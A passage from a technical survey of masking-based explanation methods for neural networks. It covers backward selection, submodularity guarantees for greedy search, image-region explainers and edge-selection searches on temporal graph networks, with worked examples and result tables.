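This is weaker than the second criterion, which rules out any smaller sufficient subset. In the film review, suppose that hiding "fine" gives 0.7 instead of 0.5. The sweep now hides "fine" first and never tries it alone. If "not" and "bad" score below the threshold together and separately, the method returns all three words, even though "fine" alone would score 0.95. Unless P equals NP, a sweep that takes only n(n + 1)/2 evaluations cannot always find a subset-minimal set, because finding one is NP-hard.

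The second proposition is that hiding the entire collection takes the score below the threshold, unless the collection includes every feature. This follows from the stopping rule, but a smaller set may have the same effect. With a threshold of 0.8 in the four-edge graph, the collection is B and C, but hiding C alone lowers the score to 0.75.

If the score is at or above the threshold with the whole input hidden, the method returns no sets. Carter and colleagues regard this decision as a default that no particular part of the input explains.

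They also describe simple functions on which the method works as intended. If the score rises with a weighted sum of the features, the collection meets all three criteria. If the score is the maximum over several separate groups of features, each sufficient only when all its features are present, the method returns each group as its own set. If the score is the minimum over such groups, it returns one set containing all of them. They do not assume that trained networks are submodular, a condition that would give greedy methods stronger guarantees.

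### Why the direction of the search matters

Forward selection can also find a sufficient subset. It starts with every feature hidden and repeatedly restores the one that raises the score most. Carter and colleagues preferred backward selection because it tests each feature alongside all the others that remain, so it can detect features that work only in combination.

A small change to the four-edge example shows how the two searches differ. Suppose the network adds 0.6 only if both A and B are present, instead of either one. With a threshold of 0.6, the smallest sufficient subset is A and B, which score 0.65. Forward selection first tries each edge alone. Restoring only A or only B leaves the score at 0.05, while C raises it to 0.25 and D to 0.15, so it restores C. It then restores D, then A, and reaches the threshold only after restoring B, so it returns all four edges. Backward selection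 starts with A and B both visible. Hiding either one lowers the score to 0.35, while hiding C gives 0.75 and hiding D gives 0.85. It therefore hides D, then C, and returns A and B.

Backward selection has a weakness of its own. Suppose another network has three edges, E, F and G, and the score

v(S) = 0.05 + 0.8 (if S contains E, or both F and G) + 0.05 (if S contains F) + 0.05 (if S contains G).

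E alone scores 0.85, so for a threshold of 0.8 it is the smallest sufficient subset, and forward selection finds it in the first round. Backward selection hides E first, because F and G can replace it without lowering the score, and returns {F, G}. SIScollection then searches the remaining inputs and finds {E}. So the first set in a collection isn't always the smallest, and running the later sweeps can be useful even if we want only one set.

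Greedy deletion has the same problem with A and B in the original graph as forward selection has in the modified one. It hides edges one at a time, but hiding A or B has no effect unless the other is hidden too. The remedy is again to search in reverse, starting with every edge hidden and repeatedly restoring the one that raises the score least. This restores D, then C, and leaves A and B hidden, the best pair to remove.

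Run to the end on the original graph, the four searches take 10 evaluations each and produce these rankings, from most to least important:

| Search | Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input, hide the most damaging (greedy deletion) | C, D, A, B | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Full input, hide the least damaging (backward selection) | B, C, D, A | 0.67 | 0.69 |
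| Empty input, restore the most helpful (forward selection) | A, C, D, B | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Empty input, restore the least helpful | B, A, C, D | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The best possible values are 0.49 for deletion and 0.69 for insertion. Greedy deletion does no better than occlusion here, even though it is designed to lower the score. If we want only a few features to remove, starting from the empty input takes more evaluations, for example 4,995 instead of 955 to find 10 out of 100. It also relies on the network's scores for nearly empty inputs, which may be very different from its training data.

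### Comparisons with one-time rankings

Carter and colleagues tested backward selection on beer reviews. They trained LSTMs, a type of network widely used for text at the time, to predict a reviewer's ratings for aroma, appearance and palate. They then ranked the words in each review in four ways:

- Backward selection scores the words again after each removal.
- Occlusion scores each word once.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the text.
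- Integrated gradients adds up the network's gradients between a neutral input and the real one.

For every ranking, FindSIS restored words in order until the score reached the threshold. The table shows the median percentage of a review's words that this took, with the maximum in brackets:

| Ranking | Aroma | Appearance | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9 (17.3) | 2.6 (10.6) | 2.4 (13.7) |
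| Occlusion | 5.1 (18.3) | 3.0 (14.9) | 2.8 (11.8) |
| LIME | 7.2 (84.0) | 3.7 (98.2) | 3.0 (57.0) |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 (89.7) | 3.7 (89.3) | 3.2 (56.1) |

Backward selection had the lowest median for all three ratings. The comparison with occlusion is the most informative because both methods hide words and measure the effect, but only backward selection measures again after each removal. For aroma, the medians correspond to about 8 words for backward selection and 10 for occlusion in a 200-word review. Backward selection needs 20,100 evaluations to rank those 200 words and occlusion needs 201, so backward selection uses about 100 times as much computation to save two words. LIME and integrated gradients did much worse on some reviews, where they needed more than half of the text.

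The effect of hiding several words together also isn't the sum of their separate effects. For aroma, hiding a single word chosen by backward selection lowered the score by a median of 0.0112, compared with 0.0209 for a word chosen by occlusion, yet backward selection needed fewer words.

This test somewhat favours backward selection, because it rewards small sufficient subsets, which are what the method searches for. The DNA experiments have an outside standard, because biologists already know the patterns that many DNA-binding proteins recognise. Carter and colleagues used 422 datasets, each concerning one such protein, and trained a convolutional network on each to predict whether the protein would attach to a sequence of 101 bases. The subsets from backward selection matched the known patterns more closely than those from every other method tested (p ≤ 0.00001 in each comparison). Subset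 length alone doesn't explain this, because three of the other methods had to choose as many bases as backward selection did.

In their image experiments, Carter and colleagues used backward selection to compare two networks that recognise handwritten digits, rather than to compare search methods. One was a convolutional network with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and the other was a simpler fully connected network with 98.3 per cent. Subsets sufficient for one network were usually not sufficient for the other. The convolutional network relied mostly on short connected strokes to recognise a 4, while the fully connected network used pixels spread across the whole digit.

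Rescoring after each removal also worked better in newer work on language models. Chowdhury and Manocha removed 40 per cent of the reasoning steps from four models, including GPT-5. The models kept their original answer in 84 per cent of cases when the search rescored the steps after each removal, 77 per cent when it ranked them once at the start, and 57 per cent when it removed them at random. With half the steps removed, the figures were 79, 70 and 47 per cent. The search is supposed to accept only removals that preserve the answer, so a rate below 100 per cent suggests that its checks and the final test did not always agree.

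Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, applied backward selection to single tokens. At each step they removed the token whose removal least reduced the probability of the remaining reasoning and the answer. A ranking updated during the search predicted later removals better than one made at the start, so a token's importance changed as others were removed. Smaller models trained on the shortened reasoning were more accurate than models trained on reasoning that four other methods had cut to the same length.

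Removing 30 per cent of a 250-token text in this way takes about 16,000 model evaluations. Singh and Hakkani-Tür did this for 8,000 texts in about 20 hours on eight H100 graphics processors.

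## When greedy search comes close to the best subset

Greedy deletion missed A and B in the four-edge graph because neither edge matters until the other is removed. If the value of adding a feature never grows as the search adds others, greedy search can't miss a pair this way, and it always comes reasonably close to the best set of a fixed size.

### Diminishing returns

A set function is submodular if adding an element helps less, or at most equally, the more elements are already in the set. For the score v, this means that

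v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

whenever T contains everything in S and feature i is in neither. The function is monotone if adding an element never lowers it. The score of the kept edges in the four-edge graph has both properties. B adds 0.6 when A is missing and nothing when A is present, while C always adds 0.2 and D always adds 0.1.

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that forward selection works well on such functions. If it picks k features, it gains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best k features would gain over the empty input. The proof compares S*, the best set of k features, with S_i, the greedy set after i steps:

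1. Adding all of S* to S_i gives a score of at least v(S*), because v is monotone. This closes the whole gap between v(S_i) and v(S*).
2. At most k features do this, so at least one of them closes 1/k of the gap or more when its turn comes.
3. That feature would add at least as much if it were added to S_i directly, because v is submodular. The greedy search takes the feature that adds most, so its next step also closes at least 1/k of the gap.

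After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 75 per cent of the best subset's gain for two features and 65 per cent for ten, and the guarantee never falls below 63 per cent. In the four-edge graph, the best pair to keep gains 0.8, so the guaranteed gain is at least 0.6. Forward selection picks A and C, which gain the full 0.8.

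Forward selection can do worse than the best subset and still satisfy the theorem. Suppose a network adds 0.2 to its score for each of four parts of a bird: beak, wing, tail and feet. One image region shows the beak and wing, another shows the tail and feet, and a third shows the wing, the tail and some reeds that add 0.05. If forward selection picks two regions, it takes the third first because that region scores 0.45, the most of any single region. Either of the others then adds only 0.2, for a total of 0.65, while the first two regions together score 0.8.

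The same argument applies when the search fixes a threshold instead of a size. If k features are enough to reach the threshold, each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining shortfall. Reducing a shortfall of 0.8 to 0.01 then takes at most about 4.4 × k features, since ln 80 is about 4.4.

### Why deletion has increasing returns

Hiding a set S of features lowers the score by v(N) − v(N∖S). Hiding one more feature i increases this drop by the amount i would add to the features still visible afterwards. If keeping features has diminishing returns, i adds more when fewer other features are visible, so hiding it lowers the score more when many features are already hidden. Hiding features then has increasing returns, a property called supermodularity.

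B shows this in the four-edge graph. Hiding it causes no drop at first, but a drop of 0.6 once A is hidden. Greedy deletion achieves a drop of 0.3 where 0.6 is possible, which is less than the 75 per cent that the theorem would guarantee for two features. Its share of the best possible drop can be arbitrarily small. If hiding C and D caused drops of only 0.02 and 0.01, greedy deletion would still choose them, for a total drop of 0.03.

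In the modified graph, where the network adds 0.6 only if A and B are both present, hiding edges has diminishing returns, so the theorem covers greedy deletion but not forward selection. Greedy deletion hides A and C for the largest possible drop of 0.8, while forward selection needed all four edges to reach the threshold.

Which case applies can change from one input to the next. Bassan and colleagues studied the probability that a prediction stays the same when the hidden features take random values. They showed that for one prediction this measure need not be monotone, submodular or supermodular. A network that answers yes if at least one of two features is on is enough to show the variety. The table gives the probability of the same answer if each hidden feature is equally likely to be on or off:

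| Input | Keep neither | Keep first | Keep second | Keep both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on, off | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| off, on | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| off, off | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

When both features are on, returns diminish, because keeping the first raises the probability by 0.25 and keeping the second adds nothing. When both are off, returns increase, from 0.25 for the first feature to 0.5 for the second. When one is on and the other off, keeping only the "off" feature lowers the probability.

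Bassan and colleagues proved that, if the features are independent, the probability that the prediction stays the same when a set of features is held fixed is monotone and supermodular when averaged over all inputs. The probability that the prediction changes when a set of features varies is one minus the probability that it stays the same when the other features are held fixed, so by the same reversal its average is submodular. For this second measure, a greedy search returns a set larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. But this gives one set of features for the whole dataset, whereas a masking search is meant to find the features that matter to a single prediction.

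### Adding the two objectives together

Many methods for images look for regions that preserve the prediction when kept and also damage it when removed. They add the two objectives:

F(S) = v(S) + v(N) − v(N∖S).

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, a paper mainly about a faster search, prove that F is submodular only if it is additive, meaning that each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. The proof starts from the sum of F for a set and for its complement. The terms cancel, leaving

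F(S) + F(N∖S) = 2v(N),

which is the same for every S. An equivalent definition of submodularity is that F(A) + F(B) ≥ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B) for all sets A and B. Apply this to the complements of A and B, then use the identity to replace F of each complement with 2v(N) minus F of the original set. The constants cancel and the minus signs reverse the inequality:

F(A) + F(B) ≤ F(A ∪ B) + F(A ∩ B).

Both inequalities hold, so the two sides are equal and F is additive. Scoring each feature once and taking the top k therefore finds the best set, without a greedy search that rescores them.

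The four-edge graph is one of these additive cases. A and B each contribute 0.6 to F, C contributes 0.4, and D contributes 0.2, whatever else is in the set. When A is already selected, B adds nothing to the score of the kept edges, but hiding B as well as A completes the removal, so B's contribution to F is still 0.6. A greedy search on F therefore picks A and B, the pair that greedy deletion missed.

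This cancellation is exact whenever features interact only in pairs, but it breaks down when three interact. If any one of three edges is enough for the 0.6, the first edge adds 0.6 to F, the second adds nothing, and the third adds another 0.6, so the returns neither diminish nor increase steadily.

### The case that earlier image methods made

In *Less is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated explaining an image as a submodular problem. Their search adds one region at a time to maximise the sum of four scores. Two correspond to the two parts of F, one measures the network's confidence, and one rewards regions that differ from each other. They stated that the sum is monotone and submodular if each added region contributes to the explanation, and concluded that the 63 per cent guarantee applies.

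The proof assumes each region is so small that the network responds to it linearly. The gain from a region is then tiny whatever else is visible, so the proof treats the difference between its gains in two contexts as approximately zero. This amounts to assuming that the two response scores are additive. But submodularity depends on which of the two gains is larger, and they can differ even when both are tiny.

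The diversity score doesn't have diminishing returns either. It adds up each region's distance from its nearest neighbour in the set, so two regions at a distance of 1 from each other score 2. Adding a copy of one of them lowers the total to 1, but adding a second copy of the same region changes nothing. The same addition therefore lowers the score more for the smaller set, whereas submodularity requires it to increase the smaller set's score by at least as much as the larger set's.

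Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, extended the approach to object detectors, using only the two response scores. Their objective differs from F by a constant, so the proof in *PhaseWin* applies to it exactly. Their own argument for submodularity assumes that as more of the image is visible, the detector becomes less sensitive to a new region for the regions kept, and more sensitive for the regions removed. Both assumptions can hold only if the sensitivity never changes, which is the additive case again.

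The proof does not fully cover LIMA, the extended version of the first method. *Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives LIMA's keeping score a weight of 20, its removal score a weight of 5, and the other two scores very small weights. With unequal weights, the sum can be submodular without being additive, but only under strict conditions. For any two regions, p is the amount by which the presence of one changes the gain from the other, and q is the same amount after swapping which of the remaining regions are visible and which are hidden. Without the two small terms, submodularity requires 20p ≤ 5q and 20q ≤ 5p, so neither p nor q can be positive, and neither can be more than four times the other in size. The network's response must therefore itself be submodular, and any two regions must overlap to a similar degree in opposite contexts.

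Xiaochun Cao and Hua Zhang, who both worked on *PhaseWin*, also worked on all three of these earlier papers. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses LIMA's search to train image classifiers but no longer relies on the guarantee. The paper describes the search as inspired by submodular optimisation and justifies it by its results.

Those results favour the combined objective. In their 2024 work on classifiers, Chen and colleagues took bird photographs that a network had misclassified and looked for regions that supported the correct species. In one configuration, the insertion area was 0.112 with the removal score but not the keeping score, 0.145 with the keeping score but not the removal score, and 0.167 with both. The cancellation between pairs of features may partly explain this, though the experiment didn't test that.

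### What PhaseWin assumes instead

Gu and colleagues assume diminishing returns between blocks of regions instead of between single regions. They assume that F depends mainly on which blocks contain at least one selected region, and that the value of this set of blocks is monotone and submodular. Each selected region may also add a small amount, at most ε. Under these assumptions, an ordinary greedy search for k regions reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible F minus kε, and their faster search comes close to the same factor.

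The score of the kept edges in the four-edge graph fits this model exactly. The blocks are {A, B}, {C} and {D}, and ε is zero because adding B after A does not change the score.

A high F doesn't always mean a high v, so Gu and colleagues also assume that F lies between two increasing linear functions of v. They show why this is needed with an example in which v counts the pairs of neighbouring features where exactly one is kept. This v is submodular, but swapping the kept and hidden features leaves it unchanged, so F is zero for every set. With ten features in a row, a search on F might add them from left to right and never reach a v above 1, although keeping every second feature gives a v of 9.

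The block model is hard to reconcile with the combined objective, however. The identity used in the proof above also implies that

F({i}) − F(∅) = F(N) − F(N∖{i}),

so a feature adds the same amount to F whether it comes first or last. If its block contains another feature, it opens the block when it comes first but can add at most ε when it comes last. So ε must be at least as large as the gain from opening the block. Gu and colleagues' argument that their search runs in linear time requires ε to be smaller than any such gain, which is impossible for F unless every block contains only one region. The 63 per cent bound survives, but if every block has several regions, the kε it subtracts is at least the value of any k blocks. The assumptions suit a search on v alone much better. Gu and colleagues mention that objective as an alternative, but use F because it has given better explanations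 in practice.

### Partial guarantees

Greedy search still has a guarantee, though a weaker one, when the function is only nearly submodular. The guarantee depends on the submodularity ratio, γ, which Abhimanyu Das and David Kempe introduced in 2011. For a set L that the search has already selected and a group of up to k further features, add­ing each feature to L on its own produces a gain, and the sum of these gains is divided by the gain from adding the whole group. γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all choices of L and the group. A monotone submodular function has a ratio of at least 1, and a monotone function with any ratio above zero is called weakly submodular.

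Only the last steps of the earlier proof change. The separate gains of the features in S* now add up to at least γ times the gap, so adding the best single feature closes at least γ/k of that gap. After k steps, the search has achieved at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible gain. This bound is about 39 per cent for γ = 0.5 and 10 per cent for γ = 0.1.

For the score drop in the four-edge graph, γ is zero, because hiding A or B alone does not lower the score, while hiding both lowers it by 0.6. If hiding either one alone lowered the score by 0.1 and hiding both still lowered it by 0.6, γ would be 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the guarantee would be 28 per cent.

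Calculating γ for a real network requires checking every combination of L and a further group, which is even more work than exhaustive search. Sampling some of the combinations gives only an upper limit on γ, so it can show that the guarantee is weak but not that it is strong.

### Functions on which backward selection is exact

Carter and colleagues consider submodularity an unrealistic assumption for trained models, and their method returns the right sets for some functions that are far from submodular.

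When the score rises with a weighted sum of the features, whatever the shape of the curve, backward selection hides the smallest contributions first, so it keeps the best possible set at every size. Suppose four features each add 2 to a sum that starts at −4, and the network converts the sum to a probability with a logistic curve. The probability goes from 0.02 to 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98, so the gains first grow and then shrink. The growing gains violate submodularity, but greedy search still finds the best set because it only compares scores, and the conversion doesn't change their order.

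A similar argument applies to networks that score an input by its distance from a fixed pattern. If the threshold is the full input's score, the method returns exactly the features that are closer to the pattern than their replacement values are.

When the score is the maximum over separate groups of features, returns increase within a group, because the last feature completes it, but diminish between groups, because one complete group is enough. Backward selection works here because it starts with every group complete. The score doesn't drop when it hides features from the weaker groups, so it hides those first and is left with the strongest group intact.

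If the score is monotone but has none of these forms, backward selection still returns a subset-minimal set, as Bassan and colleagues point out.

### How far real networks depart from these conditions

Greedy search offers a simple test for submodularity. On a monotone submodular function, the gain at each step can't exceed the gain at the step before, because the later feature was already available at the earlier step and would have added at least as much there. So if a curve of the score against the number of selected regions steepens anywhere, the function isn't submodular, provided that the curve plots the same function that the search maximises.

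Gu and colleagues plotted such curves for two object detectors on the same image. The curve for Grounding DINO mostly flattened, with some local exceptions. The curve for Florence-2, which generates its answers as text, became steeper, so regions added late contributed more than those added early. This is only one image, and Chen and colleagues had already warned that their guarantee doesn't fully cover detectors that, like Florence-2, may not output confidence scores. But they expected the guarantee to cover Grounding DINO, whose curve also had exceptions.

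In experiments with LIMA, Chen and colleagues counted how often adding a single region changed the response by more than 0.5, using 1,000 correctly classified inputs for each of three models from 2023 or earlier. Such changes were more common in models trained on large web datasets than in one trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and most common in ImageBind, the largest model. Among 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect predictions by ImageBind, drops of more than 0.5 were more common for the incorrect ones. A large rise is compatible with submodularity if it comes early, but any drop shows that the response isn't monotone.

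These measurements show that the conditions fail, but not how much worse the greedy set is than the best one. An exhaustive search could measure this gap when the number of regions is small. The 2024 bird experiments divided each photograph into 25 regions, which gives 53,130 possible sets of five. At 1,000 model evaluations a second, scoring all of them for one photograph would take less than a minute.

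## Choosing which edges of a graph to mask

Graphs suit a masking search well because the search can remove an edge without putting a grey square or mask token in its place. It then runs the network on the remaining graph.

### How an edge affects a prediction

A graph neural network stores a list of numbers for each node and updates these lists in layers. *GNNExplainer*, by Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, describes three steps in each layer. The network computes a message for each pair of connected nodes, each node combines the messages from its neighbours (for example by adding them), and the node then calculates its new numbers from the combined message and its old ones. Removing an edge stops the messages along it in every layer. Information moves one edge per layer, so when a network with L layers makes a prediction about a node, only edges within L steps can carry information to that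 node. If the network has two layers and every node has ten neighbours, that is at most 100 edges, however large the graph is. When the network classifies a whole graph, such as a molecule, every edge can matter.

Hiding edges allows finer choices than hiding nodes. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three nodes joined in a triangle. A search over nodes that keeps all three must also keep all three edges, while a search over edges can keep any two of them. Most graph networks store an undirected edge as two directed ones, so the search has to hide both together.

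### GreeDy

Qu and colleagues introduced GreeDy and CoDy, two search methods for graphs that change over time. The same three researchers published a fuller version a year later (Gomm, Qu and Färber, 2025, *CoDy*). Both methods look for a small set of past events whose removal flips the network's prediction about a possible future event. The network outputs a logit, which is positive if the event's predicted probability is above one half and negative if it is below, so the prediction flips when the logit changes sign.

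GreeDy is greedy deletion with a limit on how many features it tries in each round:

1. Collect up to 64 candidates, the most recent past events within as many steps of the target as the network has layers.
2. Rank the remaining candidates with a sampling policy and take the top ten.
3. Run the network once for each of the ten, with that event removed along with all those already removed.
4. If none of the ten moves the logit further towards the opposite sign, stop. Otherwise, permanently remove the one that moves it furthest.
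5. Stop if the prediction has flipped. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

In an example with three candidates per round, the logit starts at 2.854, a probability of 0.95. Removing one event lowers it to 1.996, removing a second lowers it to 0.816, and removing a third lowers it to −0.052, a probability of 0.49. This flips the prediction, so the search returns those three events. With ten candidates per round, removing three events takes 30 model evaluations, while trying every remaining candidate in each round would take 189.

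Gomm and colleagues compared four sampling policies:

- **Random** ranks the events in random order.
- **Temporal** puts the most recent events first.
- **Spatio-temporal** puts the events closest to the target in the graph first, and uses recency to break ties.
- **Event-impact** removes each event alone and puts those with the largest effect first. This is occlusion, and it takes up to 64 extra evaluations at the start.

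The policy decides only which ten events GreeDy tests. Even with random sampling, GreeDy evaluates all ten and removes the most damaging one, so its results don't show how well a random subset would do. The other three policies keep the order fixed, so each round after the first adds only one new event, and a three-round search tests only 12 of the 64.

### CoDy and the rates of flipped predictions

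CoDy uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spreads a fixed number of trials over a branching set of options and gives more trials to branches that have done well. Each point in the tree is a set of removed events, and each branch adds one event to the set. Every iteration starts from the full history and moves down the tree, favoring branches whose removals have moved the logit further and branches CoDy has tried less often. CoDy then runs the network without the events in the set it reaches and updates the scores of all the smaller sets on the path back to the full history.

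When a set flips the prediction, CoDy stops extending it, because adding events would only produce larger sets. In an example by Qu and colleagues with three events, CoDy follows one branch until it has removed all three. It then goes back to the top and finds that removing a different event by itself flips the prediction. When the search ends, CoDy returns the smallest set that flipped the prediction or, if none did, the set that moved the logit furthest.

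Gomm and colleagues gave CoDy up to 300 iterations and the same limit of 64 candidates. They used three datasets: 157,474 edits to Wikipedia over 30 days, and the messages and forum posts of a student social network. They explained the network's correct and wrong predictions separately. These are some of the results for TGN, a widely used network for changing graphs:

| Search and policy | Wrong Wikipedia predictions flipped | Average evaluations for these | Correct Wikipedia predictions flipped | Correct forum predictions flipped |
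|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreeDy, random | 0.11 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GreeDy, temporal | 0.30 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| GreeDy, spatio-temporal | 0.39 | 22 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| GreeDy, event-impact | 0.28 | 69 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| CoDy, random | 0.43 | 237 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| CoDy, temporal | 0.48 | 236 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| CoDy, spatio-temporal | 0.53 | 236 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| CoDy, event-impact | 0.54 | 273 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

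On Wikipedia, both searches flipped wrong predictions far more often than correct ones. Gomm and colleagues suggest that a wrong prediction tends to come from a few misleading events, while most of the history supports a correct one, so removing a few events has little effect on it.

For wrong Wikipedia predictions, GreeDy's rate rose from 0.11 with random sampling to 0.39 with spatio-temporal sampling, with almost the same amount of computation. CoDy's best variants reached 0.53 and 0.54, but they used about ten times as many evaluations as spatio-temporal GreeDy, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of tree search from that of more computation. A fairer comparison would use GreeDy with all 64 candidates in every round, which could remove three events in 189 evaluations, still fewer than CoDy used.

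The forum data gave the only case with TGN in which a GreeDy variant beat every CoDy variant. Gomm and colleagues also ran CoDy for up to 1,200 iterations on correct predictions, and its spatio-temporal variant needed nearly 1,000 to overtake GreeDy. (They name Wikipedia as the dataset for this run in one place and the forums in another, but only the forum results match their description of it.)

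On a second network, TGAT, spatio-temporal GreeDy flipped 38 per cent of correct predictions about student messages, compared with 32 per cent for the best CoDy variant. GreeDy's Wikipedia flip rates are identical on TGAT and TGN for all four policies, which suggests a copying error, so they are weak evidence about TGAT.

Gomm and colleagues also checked sufficiency by running the network on the returned events alone. For wrong predictions on the Wikipedia data, the sets from random GreeDy preserved the prediction 93 per cent of the time, more often than sets from any other method, but removing those events seldom flipped the prediction. The network may make these predictions whenever it sees only a few events, in which case this test can't distinguish a good set from a poor one.

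### Why greedy search gets stuck

On the four-edge graph, GreeDy has the same weakness as ordinary greedy deletion, because all four edges fit within its ten places. It hides C and D, then stops at a score of 0.65 because hiding A or B next would not change the score. If the prediction flips when the score falls below 0.5, hiding only A and B would have flipped it.

CoDy can find that pair. Hiding A alone gains nothing, so that branch starts with a score of zero. CoDy eventually returns to the branch because it has rarely been tried, and then adds B. There are only 16 subsets, so 300 iterations are more than enough to cover the tree. With 64 events there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 sets of three, so CoDy must leave most of them untested and can also miss the best set.

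This kind of redundancy is probably common in these datasets. The Wikipedia data contain 157,474 edits but only 18,257 distinct pairs of editor and page, an average of nearly nine edits per pair. If an editor has changed the same page nine times, removing one of those edits may deprive the network of almost no information.

Event-impact sampling makes this worse for GreeDy. It ranks events by the effect each has alone, so events that can replace one another rank last and may never be among the ten. This may be why GreeDy flipped fewer wrong Wikipedia predictions with event-impact sampling than with spatio-temporal sampling, despite using three times as many evaluations.

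GreeDy also depends more than CoDy on its early choices, because it never restores an event it has removed, while CoDy can recover from a poor start by trying another branch. Switching from random to spatio-temporal sampling improved GreeDy by 485 per cent on average and CoDy by 37 per cent on a measure that combines the flip rate with the size of the sets. Gomm and colleagues suggest running GreeDy first and, if it fails, continuing with CoDy from the same tree.

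The cap on candidates limits both searches. In a test on TGAT, CoDy flipped more predictions with a cap of 96 events than with a cap of 64, without additional iterations, so some sets that flip a prediction include events outside the most recent 64.

### When the search must reach a chosen prediction

GreeDy and CoDy succeed if the prediction changes at all. Yu and Ha's *From Explanations to Interventions* (September 2026) sets a harder goal, in which the prediction must change to a specified alternative. The networks in the study predict the next item from a catalogue, such as the next piece of content that a student on an online course will open. The alternatives were the items that the network had ranked second, fifth and tenth.

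The search may make at most two edits to the history. Each edit can remove an event, insert one, move one in time or connect one to a different node. In one case, the network predicted that a student would open item 5993, and the specified alternative was item 6659. Removing a single earlier interaction lowered the logit of 5993 from 4.46 to 3.12 and raised that of 6659 from 2.13 to 3.57, making 6659 the top prediction.

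Yu and Ha compared two main ways of choosing edits from a shared pool. Black-box greedy search runs the network on each edit separately, keeps those that help most, and tries them in pairs. Trace-guided search ranks the edits using a record of how the network reached its prediction, which lists the past events that counted for or against each item. It then runs the network on at most 32 of the edits and tries pairs of the best eight. On four datasets with 3,000 cases each, trace-guided search kept 85.7 to 93.6 per cent of greedy search's success rate with 75 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the network. Running time fell by less, because building the record also takes time. On Wikipedia, the average time per case fell from 1.25 seconds to 0.59.

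Yu and Ha also tested random selection and a preference for recent events, with the same limits on the number of edits. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over three separately trained copies of the network and calculated from the differences that Yu and Ha report:

| Dataset | Black-box greedy | Trace-guided | Random selection | Recent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.7 | 30.4 | 18.0 | 16.9 |
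| Reddit | 38.9 | 36.6 | 23.7 | 8.9 |
| MOOC (online courses) | 82.0 | 77.2 | 51.9 | 44.2 |
| LastFM (music) | 66.0 | 56.3 | 37.3 | 35.8 |

Greedy search beat random selection by 15 to 30 percentage points and trace-guided search beat it by 12 to 25, though greedy search also used more evaluations. Random selection here is a small search that draws edits at random, evaluates them with the network and keeps one that works. Preferring recent events did worse than random selection on all four datasets, although it had helped GreeDy. The two studies differ in their goals, networks and permitted edits, so this result doesn't contradict Gomm and colleagues, but it shows that recency isn't always a good guide.

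Yu and Ha also compared trace-guided search with exhaustive search on pools small enough to test every edit and every pair of edits. On these four datasets, trace-guided search solved 83 to 93 per cent of the cases that exhaustive search solved, while examining about a twelfth as many options.

Their results are mostly about edits other than masking. In a separate test, removing a single event reached 19.3 per cent of the second-ranked alternatives but only 1.1 per cent of the tenth-ranked ones. Trace-guided search lost 1.7 per cent of its successes without removals and 28.1 per cent without insertions. It needs a network that exposes its reasoning, so it can't replace greedy search when only the scores are available.

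### Soft masks, subgraph search and edge ordering

Greedy deletion is one of several ways to choose edges. Another is GNNExplainer (Ying et al., 2019), which gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and tunes all the weights at once by gradient descent. The objective rewards a high probability for the original prediction, penalises the total weight, and pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. The method then discards the edges with low weights.

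A soft mask of this kind can detect redundant edges that occlusion misses. Suppose the four-edge network responds to weights a, b, c and d with the score

v = 0.05 + 0.6(1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)) + 0.2c + 0.1d,

and the method maximises v minus 0.15 times the total weight. With A and B at full weight, a small change to either has no effect, just as in occlusion. With both at one half, raising either increases the score at a rate of 0.3, so the method can tell that they matter. If A starts slightly ahead of B, the weights of A and C end at 1 and those of B and D at 0, and A and C are a best pair to keep. If A and B start exactly equal, they stay equal and both settle at 0.75, so the mask keeps both. Small differences in the starting weights can therefore change the explanation, and Lu and colleagues criticise methods of this type for giving different answers on different runs.

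SubgraphX, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2021, searches a tree as CoDy does but looks for a subgraph to keep. It scores each candidate by its Shapley value, the average amount the subgraph adds to the output when combined with different selections of the rest of the graph. Estimating that average takes many evaluations per candidate.

EiG-Search takes about 300 evaluations in total for 100 edges, compared with 5,050 for a full greedy sweep. It scores each edge once, sorts the edges by score, and tests the top two, the top three and so on. It returns the set S with the highest value of v(S) − v(N∖S), so it also chooses the size of the explanation. Lu and colleagues argue that this size should vary between inputs. For example, a molecule with two nitro groups needs a larger explanation than a molecule with one.

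On Mutagenicity, a collection of molecules, Lu and colleagues measured an average time per explanation of 0.14 seconds for EiG-Search, 1.44 seconds for GNNExplainer and 419.8 seconds for SubgraphX. EiG-Search also had the best fidelity of the methods they compared, but they measured fidelity with the same difference that EiG-Search maximises. In a more informative test, they applied EiG-Search's sorting and size selection to five other ways of scoring edges or nodes. All five improved, but EiG-Search's own edge scores still gave better results.

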